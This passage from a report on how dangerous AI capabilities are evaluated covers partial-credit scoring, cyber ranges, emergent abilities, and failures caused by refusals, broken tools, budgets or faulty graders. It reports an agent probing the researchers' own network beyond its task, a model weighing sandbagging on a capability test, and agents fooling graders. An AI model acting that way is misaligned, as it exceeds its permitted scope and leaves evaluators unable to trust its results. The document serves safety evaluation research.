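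Component tests have the opposite weakness. An agent starts each one with the earlier work already done and never has to decide what comes next. If a model passes each of a task's four components 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 41% of the time, even if combining the components adds no difficulty. GLM-5.2's results suggest that combining them does add difficulty. A developer who wants to claim that a model can't do the whole task can use component tests to find which part the model can't do, but needs a complete run to find out whether it can combine the parts.

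### Scoring checkpoints from logs in DeepRed

AISI built its own ranges, so it could define the steps in advance. DeepRed adds checkpoints to existing capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers chose ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each with a public writeup by someone who had solved it, and turned each writeup into a list of checkpoints. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it reached, all weighted equally.

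Al-Kaswan and colleagues adopted partial credit because no agent in preliminary tests obtained the root flag, the string that proves full control of the machine, in any of the ten challenges. Outcome scores would therefore have given them almost no information. They had also prepared 20 harder challenges, which they set aside for later.

They then tested agents built on ten models, running each model three times on each challenge with at most 60 actions per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the checkpoints on average. The next best model reached 22%, and the weakest 5%. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, then tended to get lost, repeat failed commands, or start again. Some broke into the machine as an ordinary user and then looked for the flag without trying to gain full control. These agents had completed a hazardous step but would have scored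 zero if only the outcome counted.

The best AI agents available when the researchers ran the tests might have scored higher than 35%. To keep costs down, the researchers excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The best model they tested, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was priced exactly at the $10 output limit. All ten agents also used the same scaffold, and some models might have done better with another.

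Relying on public writeups creates other problems. A model's training data may have included the solution, so the model might reach a checkpoint by recalling the answer. The researchers filtered writeups out of the agents' web searches, but they could not check the companies' training data. A writeup may also leave out steps its author thought obvious, or describe only one of several possible routes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend separate lists of checkpoints for challenges with more than one route, though they found no such cases among the runs they examined by hand.

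Somebody must then read each log and decide which checkpoints the agent reached. To find out whether people would agree, the researchers took 60 logs from agents built on three models and had each log labelled by two of a group of four human raters. At first a log could take several hours to label, but with practice the raters needed less than an hour.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If raters agree on a share *a* of the labels and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, 90% agreement when chance would give 50% is a kappa of 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.78. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for the whole panel,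 was 0.819. People who understand the challenge can therefore apply these checkpoints fairly consistently.

Hours of expert reading are too expensive for routine testing, so the researchers also built an automated method. One language model summarises the log, and a second reads the summary and labels the checkpoints. They compared the labels from 12 combinations of models with those from the human raters. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, had a kappa of 0.72, close to the agreement between the humans. It took a few minutes per log.

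Some other combinations were useless. Whenever Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summary, the kappa was negative, from −0.11 to −0.33, whichever model judged it. But Grok 4.1 Fast did well as a judge when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summary, with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers think poor summaries remove or distort the technical evidence before the judge sees it. An evaluator who uses this method for a danger test could easily record a new kind of misleading zero, where the agent reached a checkpoint but the summary left it out.

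No agent obtained a root flag in the preliminary tests, so the 60 logs probably contained few or no successes at the final stages. The comparison behind the 0.72 is therefore good evidence that the method can recognise early and middle checkpoints, but weaker evidence that it can recognise late ones, which matter most when an evaluator wants to know how close an agent came to full control.

Checkpoints also cover only the assigned route. In one DeepRed run, after the target machine shut down, the agent scanned the researchers' local network and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it. No checkpoint covered this, so the agent would have earned no credit for what was arguably its most worrying behaviour.

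### Zero Energy, a range with no planned route

By late 2026 "The Last Ones" had become too easy for the strongest models, and AISI had built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section of the network.

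OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the objective in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, which would have fitted within AISI's budget for "The Last Ones". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI regards the results as a lower bound.

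The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a security feature normally found on such machines. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

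Partial credit is harder to apply to a range like this, which has no planned route. The designers of "The Last Ones" could list 32 steps because they had built the route themselves. Here an evaluator has no ready list to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts, and so cannot readily tell whether the model stopped at the first obstacle or just before the last.

Even a list based on the designers' expectations could have been wrong. Help Net Security reports that a network configuration mistake let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. If AISI had made those machines the first checkpoints, a run that took control of the research section could have missed them all. The missing points would have indicated a shortcut, but not whether the agent could break into the outer machines.

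Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by writing the list of checkpoints after somebody has solved the range. DeepRed used human writeups for this, and evaluators could also use the transcripts of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. They could extract the main stages, allow for more than one route, and then count how many stages GPT-5.6 Sol reached in its transcripts. Because the checkpoints would no longer be defined in advance, evaluators would have to finalize the list before reading the failed runs, or risk choosing stages that made the older model look better or worse than it was.

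## Whether partial progress predicts completed attacks or real harm

Checkpoints are useful only if reaching them predicts danger, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. An attack may do its damage only at the last step, in which case a run that stops earlier is harmless. An evaluator who chooses the steps after reading the transcripts can find progress in almost any run. Early steps are also often easy. Network administrators scan their own machines every day, so it isn't alarming when an agent does the same.

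### Attacks that do harm only when finished

Some attacks are worthless until they are complete. If an agent tries to disable a pump but gets no further than the office computers, the pump keeps running. The agent's progress could still be a warning, because the number of steps it completed might predict that the same agent would finish with more attempts or a larger budget, that the next model will finish, or that a person could finish from where the agent stopped.

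The evidence that partial progress predicts completed attacks is strongest when the same agent is given a larger budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two attack scenarios, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". Each tenfold increase in computing effort added about as much progress as the one before, and AISI saw no levelling off. Some runs completed "The Last Ones", and all of them would have failed on a budget of 10 million tokens.

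Other agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, stop improving well short of the end. The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 points. Hacking tasks seem closer to the mathematics, because all ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

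An evaluator can measure the effect of a larger budget by running the agent for longer, instead of predicting it. Repeating the attempt is less practical when success is rare. An agent that finishes 1% of its runs needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of finishing once. At roughly $85 a run, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, that would cost about $25,500. Step counts are cheaper, but an evaluator can't use them to tell an agent that finishes 1% of the time from one that never will.

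### The next model

On "The Last Ones", the average number of steps completed rose before any model finished the range, so an evaluator tracking that average would have had some warning of Claude Mythos Preview's result. This is weak evidence that step counts add anything to what evaluators already knew, because it comes from one sequence of models on one range. The models were also getting better at most hacking tasks in those months, so scores on short, separate tasks might have given the same warning.

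A failure by today's best model is weak evidence that its successor will also fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six benchmarks and counted a task as solvable only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks. On the hacking tasks, the gains were largest among the hardest ones.

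Predicting when the next model will complete an attack is harder. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, so an evaluator relying on either one would have overestimated how much time defenders had left. AISI does not know whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend.

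### All-or-nothing scores and sudden jumps

Researchers have reported that language models show "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If dangerous abilities appear this way, there may be no partial progress to observe beforehand. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

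Their argument uses the same arithmetic as an attack chain. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*^10, and the average number of wrong digits is 10(1 − *p*). If successive models raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 5 to 3 to 1, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who marks only whole answers would see almost no ability in the first two models and then a surprising new ability in the third.

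Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. The ability appeared suddenly as the models got larger when only whole answers were marked, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were marked by how many digits were wrong. With enough test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero also did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also created artificial jumps in image models' scores, for instance by counting a success only when the model classified every image in a set correctly.

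Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance on two multiple-choice tests still began to improve only after the model's training error fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) measured error on addition problems on a continuous scale and found that the results of different training runs still fell into two separate groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but still reports abrupt changes in small models.

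Newer evidence also points to gradual change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the classic sharp transition. But Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real jumps are impossible, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists think their work doesn't fully dispel the idea that such jumps happen. The safest conclusion is that an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look sudden, but some improvement may really be sudden.

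These studies mostly concern models that answer questions, and there is much less evidence on agents. "The Last Ones" fits the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, since step counts rose gradually and completed attacks then appeared within weeks. "Zero Energy" could fit either view. GPT-5.6 Sol failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded, but without checkpoints nobody can tell whether the improvement was gradual.

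Real jumps in completion rate are likely when an attack has a bottleneck. If one step stops an agent every time, a successor that can pass that step may finish often, even though the earlier agent never did. A step count gives little warning of this because it stays the same until an agent gets past the bottleneck.

### A person who takes over

Very little evidence shows whether a person could finish an attack that an agent has abandoned, although this may be the most realistic danger. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports the closest case, in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. This was a single observation, and a model rather than a person took over. RAND also warns that agents may be able to exploit systems whose owners have only partly patched them or not fully dealt with an earlier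 incident. A failed attack could therefore help the next attacker even if nobody planned a handover.

The way agents fail suggests that a person could often help them recover. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or fix their own errors. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar agents that lost track of their situation and could not recover from simple errors without human help. The report's wider conclusion, that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks alone, came before Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones". Its description of the errors is still useful because a competent person could correct many of them, though a novice might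 not notice them.

Irregular argues that single-task tests miss these failures and so underestimate the risk. For an agent working alone, such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because missing the agent's failures makes it look more capable than it is.

Evaluators could directly test whether a stalled agent's partial progress helps people finish an attack. They could give one group the network as the agent left it, along with the transcript, and give another group an untouched copy. If the first group finished more often or sooner, the difference would measure how much the agent's progress helped them. It might help little if they first had to work out from a very long transcript what the agent did.

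### Choosing the steps afterwards

An evaluator who compares two equally good agents on enough steps will probably find a difference by chance. With 20 independent steps, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same worry about emergent abilities. Researchers can combine BIG-Bench's tasks, of which there are at least 220, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so a few sudden jumps would probably turn up by chance. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the steps before seeing the runs and reporting all of them.

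A laboratory trial shows how much the choice of steps can matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied people helped by language models, not agents. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no language models.

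The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped people finish (*P* = 0.759).

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

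Hong and colleagues had also registered a milestone for each task before the trial began, as a measure of partial success:

| Task | Reached the milestone with models | Reached it with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA quantification | 18.2% | 9.2% |

The group with language models did better on three of the four milestones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers pooled the success rates for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no effect and a lower chance of success.

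The most striking result comes from an exploratory analysis that divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the first step of each task being only to report having started it. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent coin tosses, in which case a lead that large would happen by chance about once in 180,000 times.

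The choice of threshold also affected the result. One of the 22 steps in virus production required participants to get new DNA working in more than 5% of their cells, and the group with models was ahead on that step. The registered milestone used a threshold of 25%, which ten people in each group reached. The researchers may have had a good reason to use the lower threshold in the later analysis, but an evaluator who wanted a particular result could have chosen the threshold that produced it.

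The step results neither overturn nor confirm the main result. A group can get further without finishing more often. In molecular cloning, the group with models led at every step except the last, where slightly fewer of them succeeded. But a fairly consistent lead would be surprising if the models were useless. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, but their trial ended after eight weeks and did not test this.

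The trial also can't show whether an agent's partial progress predicts completed attacks or real harm. A participant could get good advice from a model and still fail by handling the cells clumsily, whereas an agent on a computer network carries out its own plan. Hong and colleagues add that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are changing.

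### Easy steps and rare ones

Giving every step the same weight, as DeepRed does, rewards agents for easy work. In the laboratory trial, people with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Submitting a request is easy, but the rest of the task depends on choosing the right materials.

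A step should count for more if few attackers could do it without help and the rest of the attack depends on it. Suppose an attack requires ten steps, and a criminal group can do nine of them 95% of the time but the remaining one only 5% of the time. The group succeeds in about 3% of its attempts. An agent that reliably does the nine routine steps for the group raises this to 5%. An agent that reliably does only the hard step raises it to 63%. If every step counted equally, the first agent would score nine out of ten and the second would score one, even though the second is far more dangerous.

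An evaluator could correct this by giving each step a weight of log(1/*p*), where *p* is the attacker's own chance of passing it. The chances multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add, and the total weight of the steps an agent can reliably do shows how many times more likely the agent makes a completed attack. In this example, the hard step is worth about 58 routine ones. The weights depend on the attacker, since a step that stops an amateur may be routine for an intelligence agency. A difficult step that the attacker could skip should get no weight.

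Developers know their models best, but if they estimate these chances themselves, they benefit from putting low weights on whatever their models do well. Outside security experts have less of a conflict of interest, and researchers have already asked them for similar estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts saw the hardest Cybench task that an imaginary model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Repeating the question with harder tasks gave a rough conversion from benchmark scores to risk.

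Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of nine kinds of attack. They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance of success at each step. They combined these estimates with the number of attackers, how often each one attacks and the damage from a successful attack to calculate the expected damage per year. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk. Nine experts estimated AI's effect for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts made estimates at a larger scale.

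Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, where an evaluator would most want reliable weights. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts, with less uncertainty. Both studies start from tasks that a model can solve, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method to steps reached in a failed run. For example, an evaluator could ask the same experts what a criminal group could do with an agent that reliably reaches step 16 of "The Last Ones".

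In the laboratory trial, specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers had also planned on 58.5% of the internet-only group succeeding at molecular cloning, but only about 18% did, and cell culture was easier than they had expected. If experts had set weights for these tasks in advance, they would probably have given cell culture too much weight and cloning too little.

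## Failures that do not come from a lack of skill

Knowing where an agent stopped helps an evaluator judge its skill only if a lack of skill stopped it. Evaluators can detect most other causes by reading transcripts and checking the test.

Much of the evidence from hacking tests comes from UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts. AISI summarised the study in October 2025 and reports it in full in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. It gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Two developers released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI does not name the models but labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest for each developer.

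The agents worked on a Linux machine with five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for reverse-engineering software and one for submitting the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or exceeded its model's context window. Whenever the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To find out whether the scores reflected what the models could do, AISI first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. It then compared transcript lengths, counted messages and tool calls, and searched for telling phrases. Finally, it had another model, GPT-4.1, label the messages in transcripts from ten unsolved and ten solved tasks.

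### Refusal

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and some also run filters that block them.

AISI noticed that about 30% of B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, and the scaffold treated it as a wrong answer and continued the run. The model called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

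A phrase search also found refusals in 10% of B5's transcripts and warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31%. In AISI's shorter summary, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy detector in 30%, but the full study attributes both figures to B5 and a 30% refusal rate to B4.

Refusals can determine almost the whole score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of the 39 tasks in Cybench. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 runs and scored 9.4%, which means it solved the task in all 11 other runs, though those tasks may have been easier.

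After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% in a new set of runs. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the new runs took place later and OpenAI's own systems may also have changed. A smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored slightly lower after verification. Still, Sol's first score greatly understated its hacking ability.

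Evaluators should count refusals separately and look for them in tool calls as well as messages. Kassianik and colleagues' software flagged a message if it contained an apology or policy phrase but no tool call, or if the provider reported that a filter had blocked the output. The first rule would have missed many of B4's refusals, because B4 put them inside tool calls. If a model refuses, evaluators can rerun the tasks on a helpful-only version. The post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least this much access.

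### Giving up early

Some agents stop trying without refusing. They decide that the task is impossible, ask the user for help or summarise their progress, and then make no further tool calls. In AISI's study, A1, B2 and B3 did this on some tasks. In one case, A1 wrote a long message explaining that it could not continue without certain program files. All three models tended to write longer messages as a run went on, and they called tools less often when their messages were long.

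AISI's summary reports that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages contained something like "The task can't be solved with the information provided". AISI had instructed the models to call a tool on every turn, but two agents did so on fewer than half their turns. AISI's scaffold automatically told agents to continue, so doing that is not always enough to fix the problem.

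An evaluator can detect giving up by plotting tool calls over a run. A long stretch of messages with no tool calls suggests that the agent stopped working long before the budget ran out. Labelling the messages with a language model is more precise but less complete. AISI's labelling found almost nothing wrong with B5, although the phrase search had found refusals in 10% of B5's transcripts. The labelling covered only a few tasks and left out the models' private reasoning, and AISI only spot-checked its accuracy. AISI therefore recommends using several methods.

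Kirgis and colleagues also cite a model that considered underperforming on a capability test before answering honestly, so evaluators can't assume an agent did its best.

### Missing or broken tools

An agent that reports a missing file may be right. The environment can also lack a program that the task requires, or a tool can time out. Occasional faults add up over a long run. If each tool call has a 10% chance of failing and a task needs 20 calls, every call will work the first time in only about 12% of runs. The agent can retry a failed call, but it may instead conclude that a sound approach doesn't work.

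*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) tested this by making tool calls fail at random. Even a 10% failure rate noticeably lowered scores at every level of difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. The connection to the model's provider can also fail. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, six of the 117 Cybench runs by M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, failed because of such connection errors. Without them, its score of 76.5% could have been at most about five percentage points higher.

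Evaluators can find many of these faults from error messages and timeouts in the log. AISI checked its log for malformed tool calls and found very few, so malformed calls are unlikely to explain its results. A missing program may leave no error message if the agent never tries to use it. Evaluators can find such gaps by running a known solution in the same environment with the same tools.

### Exhausted budgets

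A token limit can hide an ability, as AISI showed in May 2026. It had set a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its hacking tasks. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of these six on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Any failures on the sixth task therefore came from the token limit.

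AISI knows that its token limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that results remain comparable over time, and because without it the newest models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer who wants to rule out a capability needs a different test, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

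Evaluators can partly check the effect of a budget without new runs. Kassianik and colleagues took completed Cybench runs, which had a limit of $2.10 each, and counted any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%. Some models' scores on AISI's cyber ranges are also still rising near the budget limit. When a model's score is still rising at that point, a larger budget would probably help.

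This method can't show what would happen above the spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing from spending more than $0.80, but the researchers had stopped its runs at $0.75. Evaluators should record which runs ended at the limit and rerun those with a larger budget.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Some failures come from faults in the task or its grader. Anthropic describes one found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight valid solutions to tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, that were marked as failures because the agents had taken a different route from the one the graders checked for.

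Anthropic's warning that a score of 0% over many attempts usually means a broken task is a rule of thumb. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, checked how often such zeros hold up. They audited 639 tasks from the production of the third version of Terminal-Bench, including 125 that no agent had passed honestly. For each task they looked for three kinds of control run:

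- In a reference run, the author's own solution should pass.
- In an empty run, a submission with nothing in it should fail.
- In a cheating run, an agent tries to pass by any means, which can reveal a grader that is easy to fool.

They combined these runs with the logs and review records and sorted the 125 tasks as follows:

| What the evidence showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
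| At least half of the failures came from the infrastructure | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by fooling the grader | 4 |
| The reference solution passed and none of these faults appeared | 78 |
| Not enough evidence that the task could be solved | 21 |

When checked, 62% of the zeros held up, at least 21% came from tasks with a known fault, and the rest remain uncertain. Two tasks show how different the reasons for a zero can be. In "iron-codex", agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although the reference solution worked. In "pipeline-tied-weights", the infrastructure failed in all 18 attempts before the agents had done any substantial work.

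Even the 78 zeros that held up do not prove that the agents lacked the ability. For 53 of these tasks, the reference solution had run only once, and the agents may have got stuck on setup and never reached the difficult part. Terminal-Bench is also not a test of dangerous capabilities, so the proportions may differ for hacking or biology.

The controls should still work for tests of dangerous capabilities. Before using a cyber range, for example, evaluators could have a person carry out the planned attack from start to finish. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist that covers task validity and grading validity separately. Evaluators also need a rule for how to score cheating. The eWeek article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimated length of task the model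 could complete rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 when cheating counted as success.

### Too few attempts

If the task, the tools and the budget are all sound, an agent with the skill may still fail every attempt by chance. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

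*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent with a higher success rate than this would fail all *n* attempts less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 attempts, the bound is close to 3/*n*. In AISI's study, a model that never solved a task had failed all 10 attempts at it, so its true success rate on that task could be as high as one in four. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. It also applies only to the version, prompt, tools and budget that the evaluator used.

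A low success rate can be enough for an attacker. An agent that succeeds 3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all ten of an evaluator's attempts. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts using the same agent has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). This matters most when failed attempts have no consequences, for instance when the attacker is looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. On a live network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block the other 99.

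*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when an attacker could make them too. An evaluator can decide what success rate *p* would be dangerous, then run about 3/*p* attempts, which is about 100 for a rate of 3%. This is cheap on short tasks. Kassianik and colleagues spent $42.47 on all 117 of GPT-5.5's Cybench runs, so 100 attempts at a typical task would cost about $36.

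### Rerunning the test without the suspected cause

There are so many possible excuses that an evaluator could explain away any failure and never conclude that a model lacks a skill. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat its failures as spurious.

Many failures also have no obvious explanation such as a refusal or an exhausted budget. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer, reports how 71 failed runs ended. In 64 of them, the agent claimed to have finished the task. Six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. A faulty grader may have wrongly failed some of the 64, but an agent that wrongly believes it has finished has made a real mistake.

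A failure should be attributed to something other than a lack of skill only if removing the suspected cause and rerunning the test changes the result. GPT-5.5's failure on AISI's sixth task meets this standard, because the model solved the task every time without the token limit. Other explanations that sound just as plausible do not meet it.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such excuse, infrastructure errors. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with strict limits on memory and processing power, and its system stopped any run that exceeded the memory limit, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs. When Anthropic tripled the limits, the errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly (*P* = 0.40). Most of the agents in the crashed runs were not on track to reach a correct solution.

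With no limits, the success rate was six percentage points higher than under strict limits. Few of the remaining failures had been crashes, so most of this gain came from approaches that needed a lot of memory. Anthropic points out that the benchmark then measures something different. For a danger test, the evaluator should ask what resources a real attacker would have. If an attacker could easily rent a larger machine, successes on that machine should count.

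A larger budget does not always help either. Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for another DeepSeek model, v4 Flash, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question on a set of questions about investigating past network intrusions. Its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the range of chance. The original limit therefore caused almost none of the model's wrong answers.

The rerun should change only the suspected cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 9.4% to 87.2% strongly suggests that refusals had hidden its ability, but other conditions also changed, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from verification. When making the repair, an evaluator can restore a missing file but should not add a hint, because that would do part of the agent's work.

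Evaluators also have to allow for luck. Suppose an agent fails ten times, the evaluator repairs a tool, and one of the next ten attempts succeeds. This is almost no evidence that the broken tool caused the failures, because if the repair made no difference, a single success among 20 attempts was just as likely to come after it as before. Four successes in the ten reruns would be much stronger evidence, because if the repair made no difference, all four would come after it only about 4% of the time.

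A rerun can also support a developer's claim that a model lacks a skill. If the agent still fails with working tools, no refusals and a larger budget, the developer has ruled out three other explanations. AISI did not rerun its 71 tasks after finding the refusals and the agents that gave up, so it does not know whether fixing these problems would have helped the models solve more tasks. It says only that B4 might have scored much higher. That evidence would not justify claiming either that B4 lacked the skill or that it was hiding it.

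## Dangerous acts outside the assigned task

Rerunning a test with working tools or a larger budget gives a better measure of how well an agent performs the assigned task, but it won't help an evaluator notice off-task acts, which are actions outside the task or its permitted scope. The grader checks only the result the task specifies. If an agent has to retrieve a flag from one machine, the grader compares the submitted string with the correct one, so the score doesn't change if the agent also breaks into a hospital's network during the run.

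Partial credit has the same blind spot, which is why the DeepRed agent that probed the researchers' own network earned nothing for it.

An agent can act dangerously outside its assigned task whether it passes or fails. Suppose it breaks into an outside company's systems to look for the flag. If it doesn't find the flag there, it fails, and the evaluator may conclude that it is harmless. If it does, it passes by a forbidden route, and the evaluator credits it with the skill the task was meant to test. In both cases, the score doesn't record that the agent can break into a company's systems.

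### The attack on Hugging Face

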